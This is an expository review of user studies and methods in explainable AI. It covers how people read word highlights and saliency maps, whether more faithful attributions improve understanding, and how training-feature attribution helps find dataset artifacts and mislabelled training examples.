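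The effects are also small. In Jacovi and colleagues' charts for random scores, $u$ ranges from about 4.5 to 5.5 across all combinations of a word's colour and that of a left-hand neighbour in the same phrase. The range is narrower for unrelated neighbours. Raising the word's own score from 0.25 to 0.75 adds roughly 5 to 6.5 units, so a neighbour can change the impression a word makes by at most about as much as a 0.1 change in the word's score.

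One response is to score groups of words instead of single words. In *CafGa* (2025), participants preferred attributions for word groups chosen by people over those for groups chosen by software 64 per cent of the time. The comparison measured preference, so it doesn't show whether people read the grouped scores more accurately.

### Blaming the wrong word

Neither study of word ratings tested data debugging, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose a sentiment classifier wrongly classifies the review "Terrific pizza from New York" as negative because someone labelled several glowing reviews of New York restaurants as negative. A developer looks at the highlighted words to decide what to search for in the training data.

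| | Terrific | pizza | from | New | York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

"York" has the highest score, but it seems less important because it follows a pale word in the same phrase. "Terrific" seems more important because it stands next to a pale word that isn't part of a fixed phrase with it. It also has eight letters, the length that got the highest ratings in English reviews.

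Suppose a difference of 0.1 in score corresponds to 1.1 units of $u$, in line with the Wikipedia experiment, and that "York" loses 0.3 units because of its neighbour, while "Terrific" gains 0.1 from its neighbour and 0.2 from its length. The developer sees "York" as if its score were 0.57 and "Terrific" as if it were 0.59. They search for training reviews containing "terrific", find nothing wrong with the labels, and never look at the New York reviews.

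"York" would still have come first by a wide margin with a score of 0.75. Misreadings of this size matter only when two scores are close. A developer can guard against them by searching for both words or by printing the scores as numbers, though neither study tested a display with numbers. Participants also judged only one word per sentence, and people who compare two words directly may do better or worse.

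### Expert readers and newer displays

All the participants in these rating experiments were laypeople. No published study seems to have measured what scores experts infer from highlighted text. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) did ask experts how helpful they found the highlighting. Five medical experts each classified 200 research abstracts by type of study. The software highlighted words according to attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that some researchers treat as measures of importance.

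The experts found the highlights fairly unhelpful, and bars the least helpful. For systematic reviews, they rated bars 1.75 out of 5 on average and coloured backgrounds 2.58. They rated the model's probability for its answer above 4 on average. These bars ran horizontally under the words, unlike the ones that removed the effect of word length, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, a developer who chose a display based on experts' preferences might well reject bars.

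Other recent studies also found that how much people like an explanation poorly predicts how much they learn from it. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), 18 computer science undergraduates tried a tool for inspecting language models. Its attribution heat map got the study's lowest median rating for ease of use, 3 out of 5, but even the novices averaged 95 per cent on comprehension questions about the tool's analyses.

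Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested a different kind of highlighting, which marks sentences in an AI system's answer that its source documents may not support. Twelve people used these answers in a quiz about the documents. They got 78.1 per cent right without highlights, 84.4 per cent with one colour, 87.5 per cent with separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences, and 86.9 per cent when the display also explained each warning. The last three scores are too close to rank with confidence, but participants clearly ranked the displays with more information as more useful.

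Wrong highlights may make readers less accurate. When Kamei and colleagues deliberately gave half the answers in a final round the wrong highlights, accuracy was 78.6 per cent on those and 90.0 per cent on the rest. The two halves used different questions, which may account for some of the gap. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked a language model's answers, some of which had the supporting facts highlighted. Highlights saved them about 15 seconds per answer but tended to make them believe the answer was correct. That tendency would be unhelpful in checking training data, where the job is to notice plausible labels that are wrong.

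## Whether a more accurate explanation is better understood

Someone can read every highlight on an attribution map correctly and still not understand the model. Researchers therefore test whether explanations produce understanding by giving people tasks that require it. In forward simulation, people predict what the model will output. In other studies, they try to catch the model's mistakes or choose the better of two models.

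### Heat maps against three training photos

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether an ImageNet classifier had labelled photos correctly. Participants saw each photo with the classifier's label and confidence. Some also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the predicted class. Others saw the three most similar training photos with the predicted label. Another group saw maps from a program that highlights whatever object stands out in a photo, without using the classifier.

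The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions, on ImageNet photos in general and on photos of 120 dog breeds.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Object highlighter | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest training photos | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the training photos than with Grad-CAM, and no better with Grad-CAM than with maps that ignored the classifier. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the training photos each made people's performance significantly worse. Grad-CAM also made it slightly worse, but the drop was not significant.

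The classifier was right about only a third of the photos. It made ordinary mistakes on another third, and the rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to fool it. Anyone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent, more than any group scored on the dog photos. Explanations other than the object highlighter's made people more likely to accept a label, which lowers the score when most labels are wrong.

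Nguyen and colleagues also left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On dogs, people with the training photos then did best, scoring 82.9 per cent. A program that accepted every label above a confidence threshold scored 81.1 per cent, better than all the other groups. On ImageNet, all three kinds of heat map now helped, but one of these was the object highlighter, so people may have gained just from having the object pointed out.

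When the classifier was moderately confident, about 63 per cent of the photos that people who were shown training photos got "wrong" had debatable labels in ImageNet.

Eleven machine-learning researchers took the same test. The six with training photos averaged 76.7 per cent, and the five with Grad-CAM averaged 68.0 per cent. This fits the lay results, but the sample is very small.

### Learning to predict a classifier

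A participant can reject the label "bee eater" because they can see that the bird is a lorikeet, without learning anything about the classifier. Forward simulation, in which people predict the classifier's output, avoids this problem if the classifier is often wrong, because people then have to predict its mistakes. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), an early example, found that maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation helped participants, but they still correctly predicted only 60.7 per cent of the network's outputs.

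Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 crowd workers for three such experiments. Each person studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. They did this three times, with different images each time. Maps accompanied only the studied images, because maps shown during the test could reveal the classifier's answers. For example, if a method marked the left edge for one class and the right edge for the other, people could use its maps to score perfectly without understanding the classifier.

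The researchers scored each method by

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who studied with maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who studied without maps}}$$

combined over the three rounds. For example, people averaged about 82.5 per cent with Grad-CAM in the first experiment and 61.6 without maps, so its utility was 1.34. An asterisk marks a significant improvement.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Kit and red foxes |
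|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Attribution maps clearly helped in the husky experiment, which is the closest to looking for an artifact because the classifier relied on the background. They also helped people learn how a classifier told two plant families apart by their leaves. No method helped in the fox experiment, where half the classifier's answers were wrong.

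More faithful methods were not more useful, and if anything were slightly less useful. However, the researchers measured faithfulness by deleting the highlighted pixels, a flawed method that may partly explain the weak relation.

For the foxes, they had more success with another explanation. Maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. A map can show that the ear matters without showing whether a pointed or a round ear counts toward the class. This seems a plausible reason, but with only three pairs of classes, some other difference between the experiments could produce the same pattern. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related ambiguity. Readers can't tell from a map for "husky" whether it explains why the animal was classified as a husky at all or why it was classified as a husky and not a shih-tzu.

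### A model trained on the wrong vehicles

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, studied a case closer to the problem of wrong labels. They trained one network to detect buses and trains using correct labels, and another using data in which every photo labelled as containing a bus or train actually showed a car, van or truck.

The 43 participants all had some experience with machine learning. They studied 32 photos with both networks' predictions, then answered 15 questions, mostly about which network was more likely to classify a new photo correctly. Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the researchers tested an "oracle", an artificial map drawn by simple rules so that comparing the two networks' maps always revealed the right answer. People without maps scored 67.8 per cent, with a margin of 9.7 points. The other groups scored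 as follows:

| Map | Shown only with the 32 examples | Shown throughout |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0 ± 9.1 | 48.9 ± 10.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6 ± 8.9 | 66.7 ± 9.8 |
| Oracle | 72.2 ± 9.3 | 75.6 ± 8.9 |

No group differed significantly from the group without maps after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference closest to significance was a *drop* in the group shown SmoothGrad throughout. Each group had only five to seven people, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Still, it is surprising that maps designed to reveal the answer made so little difference.

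The oracle maps may have helped people describe the fault. When asked how the networks differed, 5 of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned the mistakes on cars, compared with 3 of the 24 with real maps and 1 of the 6 without any. For someone debugging data, that description is more useful than a good score on individual photos, because it points to the training labels that need checking.

In another task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photo would change a network's answer. Five of the six people without maps noticed that blurring did not change an answer of "no bus or train". Only 3 of the 24 people with real maps noticed this, perhaps because they were busy interpreting the maps.

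Mixed results like these are common. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images and found that the maps sometimes helped, but often had no effect or made people perform worse. The choice of attribution method mattered surprisingly little. In tasks about the AI itself, such as predicting its output, the maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong. This is mildly encouraging for debugging, which mostly deals with wrong outputs.

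### Moving the highlight by a known amount

Real attribution methods differ in sharpness and complexity as well as faithfulness, so comparing them can't show the effect of faithfulness alone. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by creating their own data and attribution maps.

Each of the 200 participants saw curves of 200 points. Every curve was a random walk with a 30-point peak (class A) or valley (class B) added at a random position. A heat map over the curve supposedly showed what an AI had used to classify it. Participants needed the map to identify the added feature, because the random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size. There was no AI, and the answer attributed to it was always the true class.

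The maps overlapped the true feature by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, and each participant saw only one of these levels. To get 70 per cent, for instance, the researchers moved the highlight 9 points to the left or right without changing its colours or smoothness. Even a perfect map showed only where the feature was, so participants had to look at the curve there and work out that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

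Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves, learning after each one whether they were right, and then for 20 more without feedback. This table gives their accuracy on the last 20, where guessing would give 50 per cent, with intervals calculated from the published standard deviations. The last column counts the people who could describe the rule afterwards.

| Overlap | Average accuracy | 95% interval | Described the rule |
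|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 62–76% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 57–68% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 51–58% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 49–56% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70 per cent overlap than at 100 per cent (95 per cent interval 7.0 to 22.2). The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, with an estimated drop of 6.6 points and an interval from a drop of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. Many competing attribution methods may differ in faithfulness by about as much as these last two conditions, so the study leaves open whether choosing the slightly more faithful method helps anyone.

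Going from 70 to 55 per cent made little difference, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. They think this suggests a threshold somewhere between 70 and 100 per cent. But people at 70 per cent were already close to guessing and had little room to get worse. The estimated drops from 100 to 85 and from 85 to 70 were also similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points, so a steady decline that levels off at chance would fit the results about as well.

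The averages don't show how sharply people's results were split. With perfect maps, 23 of 51 people (45 per cent) got at least 16 of the 20 curves right. Someone guessing would do that about once in 170 attempts, so these people had learned something. Many of the others stayed near chance. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate maps mainly reduced the number of people who learned the task.

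Of the 23 people who succeeded, only 12 could describe the rule. Nine described a different pattern, such as the overall trend, and two named none. These 11 may have learned to link shapes with classes without being able to explain how, and abstract curves are hard to describe. The gap between predicting and explaining limits what forward simulation can show about debugging. Someone who can predict that a classifier will call a photo a wolf, but thinks it relies on the fur, won't look for snow in the training photos.

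The study also had no group without maps, so it can't show whether a misplaced highlight is worse than no highlight or just as useless. Colin and colleagues concluded from their unrelated maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but on the leaves, people with those maps did slightly better than the group without maps.

### Maps that name what they highlight

The problem with attribution maps may be that they show which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not which features the network detected there. One remedy is to add the names of concepts. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) produces separate maps for concepts such as "yellow beak" and combines them into one.

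A language model first lists visual features that distinguish each class. A segmentation program then finds these features in photos. For each concept $k$ that passes certain filters, ConEx takes 100 image segments that show it and 100 that show other concepts, and averages the network's internal activations for each set. The difference between the averages, $\mu_k^{+} - \mu_k^{-}$, is a direction that represents the concept inside the network. ConEx uses this direction to locate the concept in a new photo $x$ and combines the result with layer-wise relevance propagation. It then blacks out the concept and measures how far the probability of the class falls:

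$$w_k = \frac{p(x) - p(x \text{ without } k)}{p(x)}$$

If hiding the beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.8 to 0.2, the beak gets a weight of 0.75. The final map is the weighted sum of the concept maps.

In the user study, 58 people saw a photo with one concept highlighted and tried to match it to one of five candidates, each illustrated by example images. They chose correctly 72.1 per cent of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.5 per cent with ACE and 34.3 per cent with MCD, two earlier methods for finding concepts. Participants could pick up to three candidates, so guessing might succeed more than 20 per cent of the time. In a separate survey, they rated sets of ConEx concepts 8.3 out of 10 for clarity, but they did not rate other methods' concepts.

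The matching test measures whether people recognise a concept, which is more than many studies do. It doesn't show whether they understand the network better, because participants didn't have to predict its outputs. The study also didn't compare ConEx with ordinary saliency maps. An earlier concept method, *CRAFT* (2022), did go through a three-part test of usefulness. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) identifies this as the test with huskies, leaves and foxes.

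The filters in ConEx are a concern for data debugging because they might make a map easy to read by removing the fault. ConEx starts from features that a language model associates with the class, and it drops concepts that cover too little of the object. Snow around a wolf or a copyright notice on an image isn't part of the object, so the concept list would probably omit it, however much the network relied on it.

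*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) instead presents a concept method that starts from the network's own filters. In one example, a map highlighted a watermark across a photo of a safe. The researchers found the filters that responded to the watermark and searched for other classes that used them. Switching off the 20 most relevant filters showed that they had helped the network recognise safes, but that it could manage without them. Experts traced the artifact through several classes this way, but no user study tested whether others could.

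### Why ratings can't replace a test

Asking people whether a map is clear is much easier than testing what they learned from it, but people can't see whether a map is faithful. In the experiment with curves, 59 per cent of people with perfect maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40 per cent of people whose maps had 70 per cent overlap and 37 per cent of those whose maps had 55 per cent overlap, where hardly anyone could predict the AI's answers.

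Baer and colleagues asked for five ratings, including understanding and helpfulness. The ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83), but their correlations with accuracy, averaged over the four levels, were at most 0.24. The correlations with accuracy were 0.28 to 0.43 for perfect maps and mostly near zero for the others. In practice nobody knows how faithful a map is, so they can't tell whether the ratings reflect accuracy.

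The questions may be part of the problem. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) points out that many questionnaires don't measure whether people think they can predict the system, and proposes a scale for measuring this. Answers to a better question might correlate more strongly with performance, but researchers would still need to check them against it.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three methods using ratings, objective tasks and mathematical scores, and found that the best method depended on the measure.

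Trust is an especially poor measure for debugging because a good explanation of a faulty model should make people trust the model less. The 65 students in the study by Bhusal and colleagues put more trust in the networks with cleaner maps, although those networks were less accurate.

### When the map is right and the model is wrong

In the experiment with curves, the AI was always right, so an accurate map pointed to the feature that determined both the AI's answer and the true class. When the training data is faulty, the answer and the true class can depend on different features. Suppose a network identifies wolves by snow. A map that highlights the snow accurately shows what the network uses, even though snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. A map that highlights the wolf's face looks much more sensible, but anyone who believed it would leave the faulty training photos unchanged.

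Baer and colleagues suggest varying the AI's accuracy and the explanation's accuracy separately, to see whether people notice flawed reasoning when a map shows it correctly. The husky experiment covers part of this, but it used only one fault, which was easy to recognise, and did not vary how faithful the maps were.

Nobody in these experiments had to find a bad training example. The participants who compared the bus detectors came closest, but they had a correctly trained network to compare with the faulty one, and an entire class was mislabeled. A developer with a few hundred wrong labels scattered among thousands would have only one network, which would be mostly right, and no obvious pattern to describe. The 54 quality testers didn't face that problem either, since they judged a dog classifier trained on random labels.

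Testing explanations with people is slow, so some researchers use language models as participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can answer without using the explanations, even when told to reproduce the classifier's output where they disagree with it. A language model that recognises a positive review can often guess a sentiment classifier's answer from the text alone, so it would score well even with a misleading explanation.

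## Highlighting the part of a training example that misled the model

Training-feature attribution marks the parts of individual training examples that raised or lowered a particular prediction. An ordinary saliency map marks only parts of the input, so it can't highlight something missing from the input, even if that absence caused the mistake.

### A gradient that reaches back into the training set

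The usual method has two steps. The first is ordinary training data attribution: choose a score $S(z_i, z_{\text{test}})$ that estimates how much the training example $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ affects the prediction or loss for a test example. The second step treats this score as if it were a network's output and takes its gradient with respect to the features of the training example:

$$\text{map}(x_i) = \frac{\partial S(z_i, z_{\text{test}})}{\partial x_i}$$

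Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, derived an early formula of this kind. Up to a constant, a small change $\delta$ to the features of $z_i$, followed by retraining, changes the test loss by $\delta$ times

$$-\nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i)$$

The last factor describes how changing each feature changes the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$, the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, converts that change in gradient into a change in the trained parameters, as in influence functions. The first factor converts the change in parameters into a change in test loss.

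Koh and Liang used the formula mainly to build attacks that flip a network's predictions by making tiny changes to training images. Their 2017 paper also mentions, in one sentence, that the formula can help identify the features most responsible for a prediction, so Bacha and George's claim that its potential for explanation went unrecognised isn't quite fair.

### One feature of one training point

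Bacha and George illustrate the idea with ridge regression, which fits a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ by minimising the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. The true rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$. Every training point lies on the first axis except one at $(0, c)$, which has label $c$, so only that point carries information about $x_2$.

Suppose $c = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, and the test point is $(0, t)$ with $t = 3$. The fitted second weight is $c^2/(c^2+\lambda) = 0.8$, and the prediction is $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$. (The true answer is 3, but the penalty shrinks the weight.) In ridge regression the prediction splits exactly into a share for each feature $k$ of each training point $i$:

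$$f(x_*) = \sum_i \sum_k y_i\, x_{ik}\, (A x_*)_k, \qquad A = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

Here $X$ is the table of training inputs, and $A x_* = (0, 0.6)$. First features are multiplied by 0 and contribute nothing. Second features are multiplied by 0.6, but only one training point has a nonzero second feature, so that feature accounts for the whole prediction, $2 \times 2 \times 0.6 = 2.4$.

This split assigns shares, but the general method uses a gradient, and the two can differ a lot. If the other training points are $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, applying Koh and Liang's formula to the prediction instead of the loss gives the gradients in the last column.

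| Training point | Label | Shares of the prediction | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.10 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.20 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0, 2.4 | −1.00, −0.72 |

The informative feature now has a negative score. If it rose from 2 to 2.1 while the label stayed at 2, a smaller weight would fit the label, and the prediction for the test point would fall. The feature with the largest score has a value of zero. Raising that value would let the first weight account for part of the label, leaving less for the second weight to fit.

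Both columns are correct, because a share and a slope are different quantities. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value assigns all of the attribution to the informative feature again, with a score of −1.44. But the result for shares doesn't validate the gradient maps that Bacha and George later make for images.

### Film ratings and copied words

The first thorough tests used text. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, which they first posted in 2021, search for artifacts roughly as follows:

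1. For a test example, often a misclassified one, rank the training examples by their effect on the prediction.
2. Score the words in the examples at the top and bottom of the ranking, for instance the first and last 10 per cent.
3. List the words that come up most often. If the artifact might be a pattern and not a particular word, read the heat maps instead.
4. Change the suspected artifact in some test examples and see whether the predictions change.

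They ranked examples either by similarity, meaning how close two texts are inside the model, or by relative influence, a version of influence functions that stops a few extreme examples from topping every list. They scored the words with plain gradients, with Integrated Gradients, or with a small logistic regression that learned which words separate the most influential examples from the least.

One test used film reviews that contain a numerical rating, such as "8/10". A model that relies on the rating has not learned much about sentiment. When the researchers replaced each rating with its opposite (1 became 9, for example), the prediction flipped for 34 of the 100 test reviews, so the model was relying on the ratings. They then counted how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the five words a method ranked highest.

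The other test used pairs of sentences, where the model predicts whether the second follows from the first. Models often predict that it does just because it reuses words from the first, as in "The banker is in a tall building" and "the banker is tall". Ordinary feature attribution can hardly reveal this habit, because every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, so highlighting any of them would be consistent with it. In training examples the overlap is only partial, so the researchers took test pairs that the model had got wrong and checked whether the top word in the influential training pairs appeared in both sentences.

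| Method | Rating in top five (%) | Top word in both sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| Gradient, test text only | 64 | – |
| Integrated Gradients, test text only | 78 | – |
| Relative influence only | 0 | 32.0 |
| Similarity + gradient | 84 | 71.6 |
| Similarity + Integrated Gradients | 53 | 80.9 |
| Similarity + logistic regression | 99 | – |
| Relative influence + gradient | 98 | 37.9 |
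| Relative influence + Integrated Gradients | 78 | 39.5 |
| Relative influence + logistic regression | 48 | – |

Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that training-feature attribution generally finds the ratings more often than feature attribution does. The best combinations did very well, but only three of the six beat Integrated Gradients on the test review alone, and two did worse than the plain gradient. A developer looking for an unknown artifact cannot know in advance which combination to use. A combination that did very well on one test could also be mediocre on the other. Relative influence with gradients found 98 per cent of the ratings, but its result for overlapping words was only 6 points better than that of relative influence alone.

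The high scores for similarity on the sentence pairs also need a control. A test pair made of repeated words is likely to resemble training pairs that also repeat words, where even a randomly chosen word would often appear in both sentences. The table has no row for similarity without highlighting, so some of the 71.6 and 80.9 per cent may come from the choice of examples rather than the highlighting.

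### Punctuation in tweets and questions about basil

Both of those artifacts were already known. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for new ones, starting with 25,000 tweets that people had classified as hate speech, offensive or neither. They trained a model on 5,000 of the tweets and examined its mistakes. They saw nothing odd when they read the influential training tweets. Ordinary feature attribution highlighted the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&" after they set aside words from a list of hate-speech terms. Training-feature attribution highlighted "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is".

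To check these, they masked each one in the tweets that contained it and counted how many predictions flipped. Masking a random word flipped 1.8 per cent of predictions on average. Masking "white" flipped 33.3 per cent, "you" 13.6, "is" 12.5, "@" 10.5, "!" 7.6 and "trash" 5.0. The model therefore responded more to these tokens than to most others, even though some of these tokens have nothing to do with hatred.

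It is less clear whether training-feature attribution was needed to find them. Masking one of the six tokens from training-feature attribution flipped 14 per cent of predictions on average, compared with 11 per cent for the six from ordinary feature attribution. Excluding "white" lowers the 14 per cent average to 10. "White trash" is also an insult, so those two words may be legitimate evidence.

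The other search used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. For the question "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training example asked whether Thai basil is the same as sweet basil. The questions are worded alike but are about different topics. The researchers then rephrased every test question of the form "Is X the same as Y?". Changing it to "Is X and Y the same?" should not have affected the model's answers, but 10 per cent of them changed. Changing it to "Is X different from Y?" should have reversed every answer, but only 23 per cent reversed.

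That second result shows a serious fault that ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't strictly an artifact, because the wording isn't associated with one answer more than the other. Finding it also depended mostly on the ranking of whole examples, since a person noticed the shared wording by reading them.

### Nine graduate students look for planted words

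The same paper includes the only user study of this method among the studies covered here. The researchers planted artifacts in film reviews in three ways. They inserted one of six neutral adjectives into positive reviews, replaced names in positive reviews with one of six common first names, or made male pronouns appear only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones.

Nine graduate students who had worked with similar language models each did three tasks, with a different artifact and a different kind of explanation each time. In each task, they saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews and had to name the artifact words and the label that went with them. They could also enter their own text and see what the model predicted.

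| Explanation | Artifacts identified | Inputs tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Feature attribution for the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Feature attribution for influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

With influential reviews alone, the students found an average of 3.7 per cent of the six words, which is what you'd get if one student found two and the other eight found none. According to Pezeshkpour and colleagues, most students gave up early because they had to guess why a long review was influential. Even with so few people, it seems safe to say that whole reviews with no highlighting were little use for this task.

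The gap between 31.6 and 47.0 per cent is much less certain. Nine people used each explanation once, and the random pairing may have given one method more of the easier artifacts. The two conditions also differed in both where the highlights were and how they were computed, since one used Integrated Gradients and the other plain gradients. Students who saw highlighted training reviews worked about two minutes longer and tried more inputs. They may have done so because the explanation gave them more ideas to test, which would be a real advantage, but the extra effort could also account for part of the gap.

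The study may understate the benefit when a model fails because an artifact is missing from the input, which is where the benefit should be greatest. The researchers put the adjectives and pronouns into the test reviews as well, so ordinary feature attribution could highlight them, but it can't highlight an artifact that is missing. However, the students knew they were looking for particular words that went with a label, and a developer usually doesn't know that much. The researchers also didn't repair the training data to see whether the model improved.

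### From words to pixels

Bacha and George extended the method to images in October 2025. They first needed a score for whole training images, and chose the gradient cosine, an existing measure based on the effect of a single small training step. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss on training example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $g_t$ for the same gradient on the test example. To lower the training example's loss by a small amount $\varepsilon$, move the parameters by

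$$\delta\theta = -\varepsilon\, \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^2}$$

To a first approximation, this changes the test loss by

$$g_t^\top \delta\theta = -\varepsilon\, \frac{g_t^\top g_i}{\|g_i\|^2}$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the training example also helps with the test example. If they point in opposite directions, it hurts. Dividing the product by both lengths gives the gradient-cosine score, which runs from −1 to 1:

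$$S(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{g_t^\top g_i}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_i\|}$$

The map is the gradient of this score with respect to the pixels of the training image, averaged over noisy copies as in SmoothGrad.

The map depends on the test image as well as the training image. For a training photo of a person with a dog, it highlighted the person when the test photo showed a person and the dog when the test photo showed a dog. The network's design also affects the map. Maps from a vision transformer looked blocky because the model cuts each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels.

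Bacha and George also tried influence functions, but found the results less satisfactory because the top training images were often outliers or had a high loss. The cosine returned images that looked like the test image. This resemblance makes the explanation easier to read, but it's an odd reason to prefer a score for data debugging, because a mislabelled photo often has a high loss. The cosine divides by the length of $g_i$, which removes the extra weight such a photo would otherwise get.

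In two-class tasks, the map has a similar weakness to ordinary maps when labels are wrong. For a network with one score $z$ and probability $p$, the gradient of the loss is $(p - y)\,\nabla_\theta z$, where $y$ is 1 or 0. Relabelling a training photo changes the sign and size of $(p-y)$, but the cosine doesn't depend on size. So if the parameters stay fixed, relabelling reverses the sign of the photo's score and of every pixel in its map, but a map of absolute values stays the same. The photo's rank may reveal that its label is wrong, but the map shows only which part of the photo is responsible for the label's influence on the test image.

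### Keeping only the highlighted pixels

To check that the maps mark pixels that matter, Bacha and George ran an insertion test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. They trained a small network on 90 per cent of the training set and held out the rest. For each of 50 test images, they chose the 20 most helpful held-out images and made a map for each. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels, replaced the others with the dataset's average value, and trained the network for one step on the masked image. As a control, they kept the same number of pixels at random. The table shows the average change in test loss, so more negative numbers are better.

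| Pixels kept | Random pixels | Top pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 30% | +0.074 | −0.042 | −0.116 (−0.164 to −0.068) |
| 40% | +0.050 | −0.052 | −0.103 (−0.147 to −0.059) |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.058 (−0.100 to −0.015) |
| 60% | −0.031 | −0.086 | −0.055 (−0.096 to −0.013) |
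| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

The highlighted pixels did better than random ones when the researchers kept between 10 and 60 per cent of the image. At 70 per cent the interval includes zero, and at 100 per cent the two images are identical. The intervals treat the 1,000 pairs as independent, although they come from only 50 test images, so the intervals are probably too narrow and the results at 50 and 60 per cent less certain than they appear.

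Random pixels are also a weak baseline. Scattered dots on a flat background look unlike any photo the network has seen, and keeping a random 20 to 40 per cent of pixels made the test loss worse. If the top-ranked pixels clump together on an object, they may do better partly because they leave something recognisable. Two stronger controls would be to keep a random patch of the same size, or to keep the pixels that stand out most according to a method that doesn't use the network.

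The test also covers only helpful images that the network had not trained on, while someone debugging data wants to know about harmful images in the training set.

### A spotted sheep and a red square

Bacha and George looked at harmful training images for a sheep that their network mistook for a dog. They sorted the training images by score and examined the lowest ones, which should raise the loss for this sheep. One of the two most harmful images showed a dalmatian that resembles the sheep. The other showed a dog and a sheep together, and its map highlighted the dog.

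This is a plausible account of the mistake, and more specific than a map of the sheep would be. The fix is less obvious, because "dog" is a correct label for a photo of a dalmatian. Deleting the photo might help the model classify this one sheep but make it worse at classifying dalmatians, so adding photos of similar sheep seems more sensible. Bacha and George don't report retraining without the two photos, so they haven't shown that the photos caused the error.

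Their other example shows most clearly why a map of the test image may not be enough. They trained a network to tell sheep from cows and added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training photos of sheep, but not to the test photos. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep without it as cows. For one of these sheep, Grad-CAM highlighted the animal, which looks sensible. It could not have highlighted the cause of the mistake, because the cause was the missing square. The most influential training photo showed a sheep with the square, and its map highlighted the square.

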